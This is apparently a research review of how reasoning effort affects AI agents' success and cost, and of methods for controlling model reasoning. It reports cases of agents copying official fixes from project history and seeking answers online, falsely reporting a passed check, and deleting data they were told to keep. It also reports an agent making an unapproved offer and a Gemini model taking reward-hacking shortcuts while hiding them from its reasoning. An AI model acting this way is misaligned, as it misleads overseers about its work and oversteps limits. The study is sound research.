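In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 4,018 runs of coding agents built on 19 models. In each run, an agent tried to fix a real bug from an open-source project, drawn from the SWE-bench Verified collection. The researchers define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be getting feedback from its environment, and they describe three forms. Some agents kept extending their plans without carrying them out. Others sent several dependent commands at once, without waiting to see whether the first had worked. Others gave up or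 declared the job done based on what they expected to happen, without testing it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each run for overthinking from 0 to 10 without information on whether the fix had worked. Models with higher ratings fixed fewer bugs. But smaller models also had higher ratings, so a lack of ability could explain both the overthinking and the failures. The third form of overthinking is also close to a description of failure, since an agent that stops without testing its fix is more likely to leave the bug in place.

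A comparison within one model is more convincing. OpenAI's o1 fixed 21.0% of the bugs at low effort. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each bug at that setting and kept the run with the lower overthinking rating, it fixed 27.3%. The rating therefore identifies bad runs, but this doesn't mean the model should reason less. At high effort, o1 fixed 29.1% of the bugs and had a slightly lower average rating than at low effort (2.43 against 2.77), though it cost $1,400 instead of $400.

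The other warning came from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for coding, web browsing, science and customer service. It tested four models at two levels of reasoning, which gave 36 comparisons across benchmarks and harnesses. In 21 of them, accuracy at the higher level was the same or lower. The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. For the three Claude models, the higher level was only 4,096 reasoning tokens, which is very little by current standards.

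### Eight models, with only the effort changed

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran a much more thorough test on eight newer models. They used two benchmarks that need only a single answer, on competition math and graduate-level science, and two that need an agent. In the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the agent works by typing commands. In SWE-Bench Pro, from which they took 44 tasks, it makes changes to real software projects. For each model and benchmark, they kept the tasks, prompts and harness the same and changed only the effort level.

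More effort helped a great deal on the math problems. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the three OpenAI models, was right 25.3% of the time with reasoning switched off, 75.7% at low effort and 96.7% at the highest level tested. The results on Terminal-Bench were less orderly. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved. The highest level is "xhigh" for the first four models and "max" for the others.

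| Model | Off | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 75.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4 | – | – | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| Inkling | 42.7 | 31.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5 | – | 80.9 | 73.0 |
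| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2 | 56.2 | – | 64.0 | 69.7 |

Six of the seven models with a low-effort setting did better at the highest effort than at low effort, but the highest effort was the single best setting for only two of all eight models. Claude Sonnet 5 did as well with reasoning off as at the highest effort, and much worse at low effort. That may be because low effort makes the model use fewer tools as well as think less, while turning reasoning off only disables its thinking mode. An agent with reasoning off can still write ordinary text between commands, so these results don't show what happens when an agent writes no reasoning at all.

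GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of the 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level up, where it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five new ones. Every model failed at least one task at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest.

Chance could easily explain these lost successes, because each agent tried each task only once per effort level. If an agent has a 70% chance of solving a task at either level, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that it succeeds at the lower level and fails at the higher one, even though effort made no difference. If higher effort raised its chance to 80%, this would still happen 14% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 13 tasks at only one of the two levels, eight at one and five at the other, and 13 coin tosses split at least that unevenly more than half the time.

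To check their results, Sun and colleagues also analyzed published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per task at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run had succeeded at the lower level and all four failed at the higher one. Every model lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained 7 going from "high" to "xhigh". Chance can also produce such losses. A task that an agent solves 30% of the time at both levels would count as lost 18% of the time. The researchers found that such reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance, and they don't claim that higher effort lowers the chance of success on particular tasks.

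They argue that the reversals still matter because a user gets one run and can't know what another effort level would have done. That is true, but rerunning the agent at the same level could also turn a success into a failure. The safer conclusion is that raising effort by one level often changes the success rate too little to detect in a single run of 89 tasks.

Some failures at high effort may also be timeouts. Terminal-Bench gives each task a time limit, and an agent that reasons for longer is more likely to exceed it. These failures matter to a user with a deadline, but they don't mean that the extra reasoning misled the model.

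### Paying more for the same result

The evidence on cost is clearer. Sun and colleagues compared each model's costs at different effort levels, using only tasks it had solved at every level. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for these tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest level, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose more than fivefold. On Terminal-Bench, the cost rose 2.5-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol and threefold for Claude Sonnet 5. The largest increase for any model on any benchmark was 42-fold. Higher effort couldn't have improved the success rate on these tasks, since the model solved them at every level. A model that adjusted its reasoning to the difficulty of the task would have spent about the same small amount on them at every level.

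Part of the increase comes from longer reasoning before each command, and part from using more commands. Each call to the model processes the whole record so far, so if every call adds the same amount of text, *n* calls process roughly *n*²/2 times that amount. Doubling the number of calls therefore roughly quadruples the input cost. GPT-5.6 Sol made 14.7 calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at the highest level. By this estimate, its input cost should have risen about 3.7-fold, and it rose 3.5-fold, from $0.17 to $0.60. Input accounts for $0.43 of the $0.97 increase, and the text the model wrote accounts for the rest.

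Switching reasoning off can cost more for the same reason. On tasks it solved at every reasoning level, GPT-5.6 Luna made 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off, evidently because a little reasoning before each command let it use far fewer commands. Turning reasoning off removed the charge for reasoning tokens, but input charges rose about twelvefold, and the total cost was 4.58 times as high.

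Waiting for the agent can cost more than the tokens. Sun and colleagues estimate the full cost of a run as

*C*(full) = *C*(tokens) + *wN*/(3600*r*)

where *N* is the number of tokens the model writes, *r* is the number it writes per second, and *w* is the user's hourly wage. With the average US wage of $33.54, the cost of a GPT-5.6 Sol run at the highest level rises from $1.24 to $4.62. The difference is about six minutes of someone's time. This assumes that the user does nothing else in the meantime, which overstates the cost for people who let agents work in the background.

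Users can't easily learn from experience which effort level they need. Economists call a service a "credence good" if the buyer can't judge its value even afterward. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair doesn't know whether it needed every new part. Similarly, a user whose agent succeeds at high effort doesn't know whether low effort would have been enough, and few people would pay to run the task again to find out.

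### Copied fixes and extra checks

Higher effort also changes what agents do. In SWE-Bench Pro, the agent receives a copy of a software project. In the benchmark's original version, that copy included the project's full history, which could contain the developers' own fix for the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest level.

In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning off used the bug report and the code to fix a faulty validation program for $0.19. At the highest reasoning level, it did the same work, then searched the project's history, found the developers' fix and overwrote its own file with it. It ran the tests and confirmed that its file matched the official one exactly. This run cost $1.00. The benchmark counted both runs as successes.

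Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. At its highest reasoning level, GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks, but the restrictions stopped it. The table shows the percentage of the 44 tasks each model solved at its lowest and highest reasoning levels, with and without access to the fixes.

| Model | Original, lowest | Original, highest | Corrected, lowest | Corrected, highest |
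|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6 | 84.1 | 47.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4 | 77.3 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 56.8 | 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9 | 70.5 | 54.5 | 43.2 |
| Inkling | 18.2 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9 | 93.2 | 54.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1 | 84.1 | 54.5 | 72.7 |

In the original version of the benchmark, all eight models did better at the highest effort level, by an average of about 26 percentage points. In the corrected version, the average gain was about 8 points. Five models still improved, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed the same, and two did worse. Much of the apparent benefit of effort on this benchmark seems to have come from finding the answer.

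The size of the effect is uncertain, because a single task changes the score by more than two percentage points and each agent had one attempt. The benchmark also counts any run that costs more than $5 as a failure. This rule mostly lowers the scores of high-effort runs, and it may affect them more often when the agent has to work out the fix itself.

Agents also checked their work more at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. In the leaderboard study, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. But this is a correlation, and an agent close to a solution has more to check.

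A check helps only if it tests the right thing. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at its highest reasoning level that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the benchmark's own test of that limit. In another, GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive information from a software project. At its highest level, it ran more checks but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a saved version that the task required it to keep. Both models passed the same tasks at a lower level.

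Extra effort can also go into searching. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents software tools with meaningless names, so the agents had to find out what each tool did by trying it. In some tests, the researchers later shuffled some of the names in a cycle. An agent that remembered the old names could find a missing tool by trying its old name, seeing which tool now had that name, trying that tool's old name, and so on. Instead, agents kept using outdated names or tried everything. Higher effort raised the success rate, but only because the agents searched more exhaustively, which used far more tokens.

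### Large gains for some newer agents

Two studies from November 2026 tested newer models and found more favorable results, although their tasks mostly involve working with other people. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), agents spent a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, with email, chat, a calendar and colleagues played by a language model. The work itself is easy, but it is hard to know whom to inform, whose approval to get and what to keep private. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement.

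The researchers ran nine models at low effort and at a higher level, three times on each of 100 tasks. The table shows the average percentage of tasks passed and the cost of one run.

| Model | Low effort | Higher effort | Cost, low | Cost, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 55.1 | 68.2 | $0.43 | $2.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 48.7 | 57.3 | $1.05 | $7.54 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 48.0 | 55.3 | $1.01 | $1.38 |
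| GPT-6 Astra | 43.7 | 50.0 | $1.70 | $7.33 |
| Muse Wonder | 33.3 | 35.0 | $0.91 | $1.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2 | 47.0 | $0.33 | $2.55 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.0 | 26.0 | $0.49 | $1.46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.0 | 17.7 | $0.06 | $0.09 |
| Kimi K3.1 | 13.8 | 18.2 | $0.30 | $0.69 |

On tasks with results at both effort levels, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 26.3 percentage points with higher effort and GPT-6.2 Astra gained 13.5. The other seven models gained between 1.7 and 8.7 points, and none of those gains was statistically significant on its own. But if effort made no difference, the chance of all nine models improving would be about 1 in 512, the same as nine coin tosses all landing heads. Higher effort probably helps most of these models a little and a few of them a lot.

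The gain for Claude Opus 5.5 may be somewhat inflated. Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models, including Opus, had failed during development. If they ran Opus at low effort during development, this selection would have lowered its low-effort score more than its higher-effort score.

Choosing a different model can matter more than raising the effort level. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 55.1% of the tasks for $0.43. It still wrote messages and received the results of its actions, but it averaged only six separate reasoning tokens per run. Claude Fable 5.2 did about as well only at its highest effort level, which cost $7.54.

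*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in small teams on 240 tasks, many of them about coding, in which a teammate caused a problem or needed help. Switching from default to high effort raised the scores of five of the six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered that of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3.7. High effort cost between about the same and 4.8 times as much as the default. These gains are smaller than the largest ones in CoworkerBench, perhaps because the comparison starts from default rather than low effort.

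Kimi's decline looks like a case of overthinking as Cuadron and colleagues define it. Its score fell by 25.7 points on tasks where the agent has to notice that somebody needs help. At high effort it wrote more but used fewer tools, so it read less of the team's shared files and missed the problem.

### When the right move is to do nothing

In CoworkerBench, higher effort reduced agents' failures to take required actions by 30%, but reduced forbidden actions by only 10%. In one task, the agent plans a TV station's schedule and has to move an advertiser's show. It may not offer the advertiser a new time slot until the sales manager has approved it. At its highest effort level, GPT-6.2 Astra made the offer before getting approval in two of three runs.

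Wu and colleagues found something similar in negotiations where the agent was supposed to hold out for the best deal for both sides. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in to a pushy teammate in 90% of runs at default effort and 96% at high effort.

Coding agents have a similar problem. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. Such reports are common because people report the same bug more than once. The agents should have left the code alone, but five models changed it in 35% to 65% of cases. Some agents never tried to reproduce the bug, and others edited the code even after finding that the bug was gone.

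More reasoning effort barely helped GPT-5.4 mini, which correctly left the code alone in 61.5%, 63.3%, 64.3% and 65.8% of cases as effort rose through four levels. In the study's main experiment, the same model scored 60.5% at the highest level. The two scores at that level differ by 5.3 points, more than the 4.3-point gain from the lowest level to the highest.

Changing the instructions had a far larger effect. When instructed to reproduce the bug and then either fix it or leave the code alone, GPT-5.4 mini made the right choice 88.5% of the time. When instructed only to reproduce the bug first, it made the right choice 47.5% of the time. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents need the information that making no change counts as success, and that more reasoning about the same instructions doesn't supply it. They tested effort on only one small model, so a stronger model might infer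 this from the same instructions.

The better prompt also made the opposite mistake more common. In another test, an attempted fix had failed, so the code still needed work. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left it alone in 77.3% of cases with the plain bug report and in 93.6% with the new prompt. The prompt had made the agent more likely to do nothing, but no better at telling whether the bug was still there.

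### Trying low effort first

No single reasoning level suits every task, but letting models choose the level had no consistent advantage over picking one at random. Sun and colleagues tested this by showing models each task description and asking them to pick the lowest level that would be enough.

An alternative is to start with low effort and try again with high effort only if the result fails a check. Suppose a low-effort attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, while a high-effort attempt costs *k* times as much, or *kc*. The user always pays for the first attempt and pays for the second only when the first fails, so the average cost is

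*c* + (1 − *p*)*kc*

Going straight to high effort costs *kc*. Trying low effort first is therefore cheaper on average when *c* is less than *pkc*, which means when

*p* > 1/*k*

If high effort costs five times as much, low effort has to succeed only more than 20% of the time.

The rule treats all tasks as equally expensive, so it overestimates the savings. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at low effort 76.4% of the time, and on the tasks it always solved, the highest level cost 2.51 times as much. These numbers imply that starting low saves about 37%, but Sun and colleagues calculated a saving of only 17.4% from their recorded runs. Hard tasks probably cost more at every level, so the tasks the user pays to run twice are also the most expensive ones. A more exact rule is that starting low saves money if all the low-effort attempts together cost less than high effort would have cost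 on the tasks that low effort solves.

Some models don't meet that condition. On Terminal-Bench, the method reduced costs for four of the eight models and raised them for the other four. The cost for DeepSeek V4 Flash rose by 88%, which is possible only if its low-effort attempts cost, on average, at least 88% as much as its highest-effort attempts. On the other three benchmarks, the typical saving was 15% to 42%.

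The researchers also report that starting low matched or beat the success rate of the highest level for every model and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, for example, Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3%. But starting low allowed up to two attempts and the highest level only one, and a second attempt would help at any level. On DeepSWE, the researchers made a fairer comparison by allowing a second attempt in every case. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

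| Model | Low, then low | Low, then highest | Highest, then highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) |

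Here "highest" means "xhigh" for the first four models, while GLM-5.2 started at "high" and went up to "max". With two attempts at the highest level, the models solved 3 to 14 percentage points more tasks than when they started low, but starting low cost 10% to 38% less. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the savings look worth the somewhat lower success rate.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, a user who expects tasks as hard as these would do better to start at the higher level than to try low effort first. At low effort, the model solved less than 3% of them, even with two attempts. The rule requires a success rate of more than 7%, because the highest level cost about 13.6 times as much as low effort on the few tasks the model always solved.

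Above all, the method needs a reliable way to tell whether the first attempt worked. Sun and colleagues used the benchmarks' own tests and treated them as always correct. If low effort fails on 40% of tasks and the check wrongly accepts a fifth of those failures, the user gets a bad result on 8% of all tasks and never retries those tasks at high effort. The agent's own assessment is a poor substitute for an outside test, as GPT-5.6 Sol's mistaken report about its numerical limit shows.

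The rule also leaves out the cost of checking. If somebody has to review every result, and each review costs *v*, starting low is cheaper only when

*p* > (*c* + *v*)/(*kc* + *v*)

On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol costs $0.27 per task at low effort and $1.24 at higher effort. If checking the results is free, starting at low effort and retrying failures at higher effort saves money only when low effort succeeds more than 22% of the time. If each check takes a person six minutes at the average US wage, or about $3.35, the threshold rises to 79%. Starting low therefore suits tasks with automatic tests much better than tasks that a person has to inspect.

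Finally, the second attempt has to start from a clean state. That is easy with a copy of a software project, which the user can delete and replace, but much harder once an agent has sent messages to people. In one of the two runs where GPT-6.2 Astra offered the advertiser an unapproved time slot, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

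## Instructing and editing the reasoning itself

The effort setting changes how much a model reasons. Users may also want to control how it reasons, for example to make it work in their own language, check an assumption before relying on it, or keep notes that a program can read. The simplest way is to ask, but the open reasoning models of 2025 mostly didn't follow such requests. Other methods work better, but they require access that users of commercial models usually don't have.

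### Six rules for the reasoning

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open reasoning models 300 questions from math and science tests. Each question came with one rule for the reasoning: use a certain language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured format that programs can read), use only capital letters, or use no commas. Software checked whether the reasoning followed the rule. For comparison, the researchers applied the rules to reasoning that the models wrote in their answers.

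On average, the models followed the rule 15.6% of the time in the reasoning and 57.3% of the time in the answer. Qwen3-235B did best in the answer, at 78.7%, but followed the rule only 25.0% of the time in the reasoning. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to add 10 and 5 with fewer than five words of reasoning, but it used up the limit by noting that the user wanted fewer than five words.

The comparison somewhat favors the answer, because by then the model has solved the problem and only has to write it up in the required form. But 15.6% is still low. A model that ignored all six rules and always reasoned in English would score about 8%, because some questions ask for English and some of its reasoning would happen to fit the word limit.

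A fixed word limit would be easy for a model that writes little and nearly impossible for one that writes a lot. Kwon and colleagues therefore collected reasoning written without any rule and set the limit so that 20% of it was already short enough. A model that ignores the limit should score about 20%. The paper describes separate limits for each model, but according to its appendix, the limits in the dataset came from GPT-OSS-120B, which usually wrote the least. If those limits applied to every model, a wordier model could score below 20% even if it tried to be brief.

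No model ever reasoned in JSON or in capital letters when told to, though GPT-OSS-120B used JSON in 75% of its answers when the rule applied to the answer instead. The models were much better at following instructions about which language to reason in. DeepSeek-R1 used the right language every time, and all six models scored above the 27% that a model would get by always reasoning in English. This may be because training data contain plenty of reasoning in French or Chinese but very little in JSON.

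Models also followed the rules less often on harder sets of questions. This pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the length of the reasoning, but it rests on only five sets per model. When they told a model that it had broken the rule and let it try again, compliance rose by an average of 16.6 percentage points but stayed below 45% for every model. Part of the gain came on the word limit, because models often reasoned less on the second attempt.

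Kwon and colleagues then rewrote some of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning to follow the rules and trained the model on 238 such examples. Its compliance rose from 0.11 to 0.27, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Compliance improved most for capital letters, from 0 to 0.35, and reached only 0.09 for JSON. Another 715 examples raised overall compliance to 0.44 but lowered accuracy to 0.68.

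These results describe open models from 2025, and some newer models have much more control over what they write. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a forum post from October, reports results from CoTControl, a newer benchmark of how well models control their chains of thought. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models, and even weaker Gemini models generally did better than OpenAI's. Nobody noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. This control helps anyone who wants reasoning in a certain format, but a model that has it can presumably also leave things out of its reasoning.

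### Writing the first sentence for the model

A person can write part of a model's reasoning instead of asking for a certain kind of reasoning. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a method that inserts text into the model's reasoning, usually at the start. If a user asks for a travel itinerary without commas, the software begins the reasoning with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." The model then continues as if it had written the sentence itself.

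The researchers tested this on IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 requests with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. IFEval grades only the answer. The inserted sentence raised the success rate by 5.0 to 6.7 percentage points for three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and by 3.0 points for QwQ-32B, another open model. But the sentence also repeats the rule, and repeating a rule helps wherever the repetition appears. The reported advantage over a reminder in the prompt was only 1.9 points.

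The method made a larger difference when a document contained instructions that the model was supposed to ignore. This matters for agents because they read web pages and emails that other people wrote. With a reminder in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ignored 46.2% of these instructions. Also putting a similar sentence in its reasoning raised this to 66.4%, though the model still failed to ignore a third of them.

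The researchers also varied where in the reasoning they inserted a sentence about being a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. With harmful requests, the sentence led to more refusals at the start than in the middle or near the end. The researchers suspect that a model becomes harder to redirect once it has reasoned for a while in the wrong direction. A longer set of safety instructions led to more refusals of harmful requests, but also of harmless ones.

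Inserting text requires no training, but it does require write access to the model's reasoning. Anyone who runs an open model has this access. Most companies don't allow it for their closed models, and the researchers warn that inserting text could help people get around safety measures. The method also controls only the inserted words. The model writes everything after them, and that text can contradict them or stop reflecting them.

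### Making a habit more or less frequent

Steering vectors, like the ones researchers used to change a couplet's rhyme, can also change how a model reasons. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning behaviors: expressing uncertainty, testing an idea on an example, bringing in outside knowledge, and backtracking (dropping one approach for another).

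The researchers collected 500 pieces of reasoning and had GPT-4o label the sentences that showed each habit, such as backtracking. For each habit, they made a steering vector by taking the model's average activations around those sentences and subtracting its overall average. They estimated which layer the vector affected most, then added or subtracted the vector at that layer while the model worked on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking vector made three small DeepSeek models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The vectors for expressing uncertainty and testing examples also increased those habits when added and reduced them when subtracted.

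The researchers measured how much of the text showed each habit, which doesn't show whether the answers improved. Adding the backtracking vector makes a model change course more often, whether or not its current approach is working, but doesn't determine what the model tries next. Increasing doubt in general doesn't let a person direct the model to check a particular assumption. The method also requires access to the activations while the model runs, so only the companies that own closed models can use it on them.

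In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that smaller Qwen3 models often went over the same information repeatedly, while the largest was better at recalling relevant knowledge and checking whether its approach fit the problem. When the researchers brought the smaller models' reasoning style closer to that of the largest, without retraining them, accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose by 3.3% to 5.7%. This modest gain suggests that changing the reasoning text can sometimes improve the answer.

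### Training on corrections of one or two tokens

Training has produced the largest gains in compliance so far. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on the six ReasonIF rules, which it followed 13% of the time before training.

Suppose the rule is to reason in Chinese and the model starts in English. An editor, which is either a simple program or GPT-5 depending on the rule, finds the first violation and replaces as little text as possible, here with Chinese. The model continues from the corrected text. If it goes back to English, the editor corrects it again, until the whole response follows the rule. Training then uses only the corrections, which average fewer than two tokens. If *s* is the text up to a mistake and *y* is the correction, training minimizes

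−log P(*y* | *s*)

which makes the model more likely to write the correction at the point where it went wrong. The rest of the reasoning remains the model's own, and a separate term in the training keeps it close to what the original model would have written.

The table compares this method with three others. The first two columns give the percentage of responses whose reasoning followed the rule. Under the new rules, the model must include a draft answer between markers, divide its reasoning into fixed sections, or compare two approaches before choosing one. The last column gives accuracy on olympiad math problems when the prompt contains no rule.

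| Training | The six rules | Three new rules | Olympiad math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Imitating the whole corrected response | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| Imitating GPT-5's responses | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Corrections only, collected once | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Corrections only, updated during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

Imitating GPT-5 taught the model the rules well but lowered its math score by 18 percentage points. Reinforcement learning preserved its math ability but never taught it to reason in JSON. The original model never reasoned in JSON, so there were probably no successful attempts to reward. Corrections show the model what to write instead, so they don't require a successful attempt.

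Updating the corrections during training gave the best result on the six rules (97%) but only 34% on new rules, half the result from corrections collected once. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that the updated corrections focused increasingly on the last remaining mistakes with the six rules. Near-perfect compliance with familiar rules is weak evidence that a model will follow unfamiliar ones.

Training requires access to the model's weights, and in this case it also required a stronger model to write some of the corrections. A user of a closed model has to rely on whatever the company has trained it to do.

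### Following a procedure without catching the mistakes

A model told to reason in capital letters can comply without changing how it approaches the problem. Stricter methods have the same limit. A formal grammar that allows only certain outputs could force the reasoning into JSON without making any of the steps correct. Most people who want to direct a model's reasoning care more about its strategy, such as whether it checks its work, than about its form.

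Yakovleva and colleagues tested a strategy of this kind by training Qwen3-32B to write a draft, review it against a rule about the answer, and revise it if the review found a violation. The rules were similar to those in IFEval, such as avoiding a certain word. The editor corrected content as well as form, for example by fixing a review that had missed a violation.

The original model never completed this procedure when asked to, while the trained model did so in 92% of its responses. But of 631 first drafts that broke a rule, the trained model flagged and revised 18%. Those revisions succeeded 62% of the time, so the procedure repaired about 11% of the faulty drafts. In most of these cases the model missed the violation during its review, so a person who saw a draft, a review and a final version in the reasoning might wrongly assume that the model had checked the answer.

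The training helped with the kinds of rules it covered. On requests with a single rule, the success rate rose from 85% to 96% when the model used the procedure, and to 89% when it didn't. On other kinds of rules, the rate fell slightly, from 93% to 91%. The model had learned to carry out the steps in general, but its ability to spot violations didn't extend reliably to other rules.

### When reasoning makes the answer worse

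Reasoning before answering can also make a model worse at following instructions about the answer. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran the same models on IFEval with their thinking mode on and off. With thinking on, all five Qwen3 models followed the instructions 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points less often. Of four Hunyuan models from Tencent, three improved by 1.5 to 3.3 points and one didn't change.

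These averages are small partly because larger gains and losses cancelled out. For Qwen3, between 10% and 20% of the requests went from success to failure or the reverse. Some of this may be noise, since almost any change to a prompt alters some results. But the changes followed a pattern. Thinking helped with rules that require counting or organizing the whole answer, such as a minimum number of words. It hurt with rules that a single slip can break, such as using no commas or ending with an exact phrase.

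Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so those results can't confirm the pattern. The Hunyuan models are a fairer test because the groups were already fixed. With thinking on, all four scored 11 to 20 points higher on counting and structure, and 5 to 10 points lower on exact form.

Answer length explains much of the harm. Qwen3's answers were longer on average after thinking, and a longer answer has more chances to break a rule such as a ban on commas. Thinking lowered Qwen3's success on exact-form rules by 8.5 points overall, but only by about 2 points when its answers with and without thinking were similar in length. That comparison excludes the cases where thinking changed the length most, so we can't tell from it how much of the harm came from length alone.

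A tool may reject an agent's command because of one wrong character, even if the agent's reasoning was sound.

### Three possible causes

The first proposed cause is training that rewards only outcomes. Developers train reasoning models mainly on whether the final answer is correct, so a chain of thought that breaks the user's rule gets as much reward as one that follows it. Kwon and colleagues suggest this explanation but don't test it. The results from Yakovleva and colleagues fit this explanation, because compliance rose when they rewarded it directly. But those results show only that training can fix the problem. To find out whether outcome-only training causes it, researchers would have to measure the same model's compliance before and after such training.

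Another possibility is that the model loses track of the prompt as its own text grows. In a transformer, the attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes to the processing of the current one. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* reports that, during reasoning, these weights fell mostly on the reasoning itself and much less on the prompt. A sentence inserted into the reasoning received far more attention than a reminder in the prompt.

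This explanation has only partial support. The attention weights come from examples in a safety test, and a large weight doesn't prove that a token affected the result. The better evidence is that a sentence in the reasoning changed the model's behavior more than a reminder in the prompt did. But a sentence near the end of the reasoning worked less well than one at the start. If attention to the model's own text were the whole explanation, the later sentence should have worked at least as well, because it is closer to the answer. The direction the reasoning has already taken seems to matter too.

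The third candidate is a loose link between what a model writes and what it does next, and researchers have tested it most directly. Senthil Kumar scored how closely Qwen3's reasoning related to each rule, using a program designed to rank search results. For counting and structure rules, this score had almost no correlation with success (about 0.02). Scores were highest in the 39 cases where the model followed the rule without thinking but broke it with thinking. The measure is crude, since a careful count and a careless one would get similar scores, but overlooking the rule evidently wasn't why the models failed.

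Written reasoning does sometimes direct an agent's behavior. After it was trained to act on plans, the Crafter agent followed ones that a person wrote. But text directs behavior more reliably in some models and tasks than in others, so researchers still need to check the behavior when the text changes.

### Penalizing the words

During reinforcement learning, models sometimes find shortcuts, such as passing a program's tests without solving the actual problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for these shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, so training changed the text directly.

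Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features typical of shortcuts also became 26% more common in the model's solutions, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving much better.

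If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only slightly, from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. The 61% refers to how often the reasoning used words related to hacking, so the model may mostly have written less about each shortcut.

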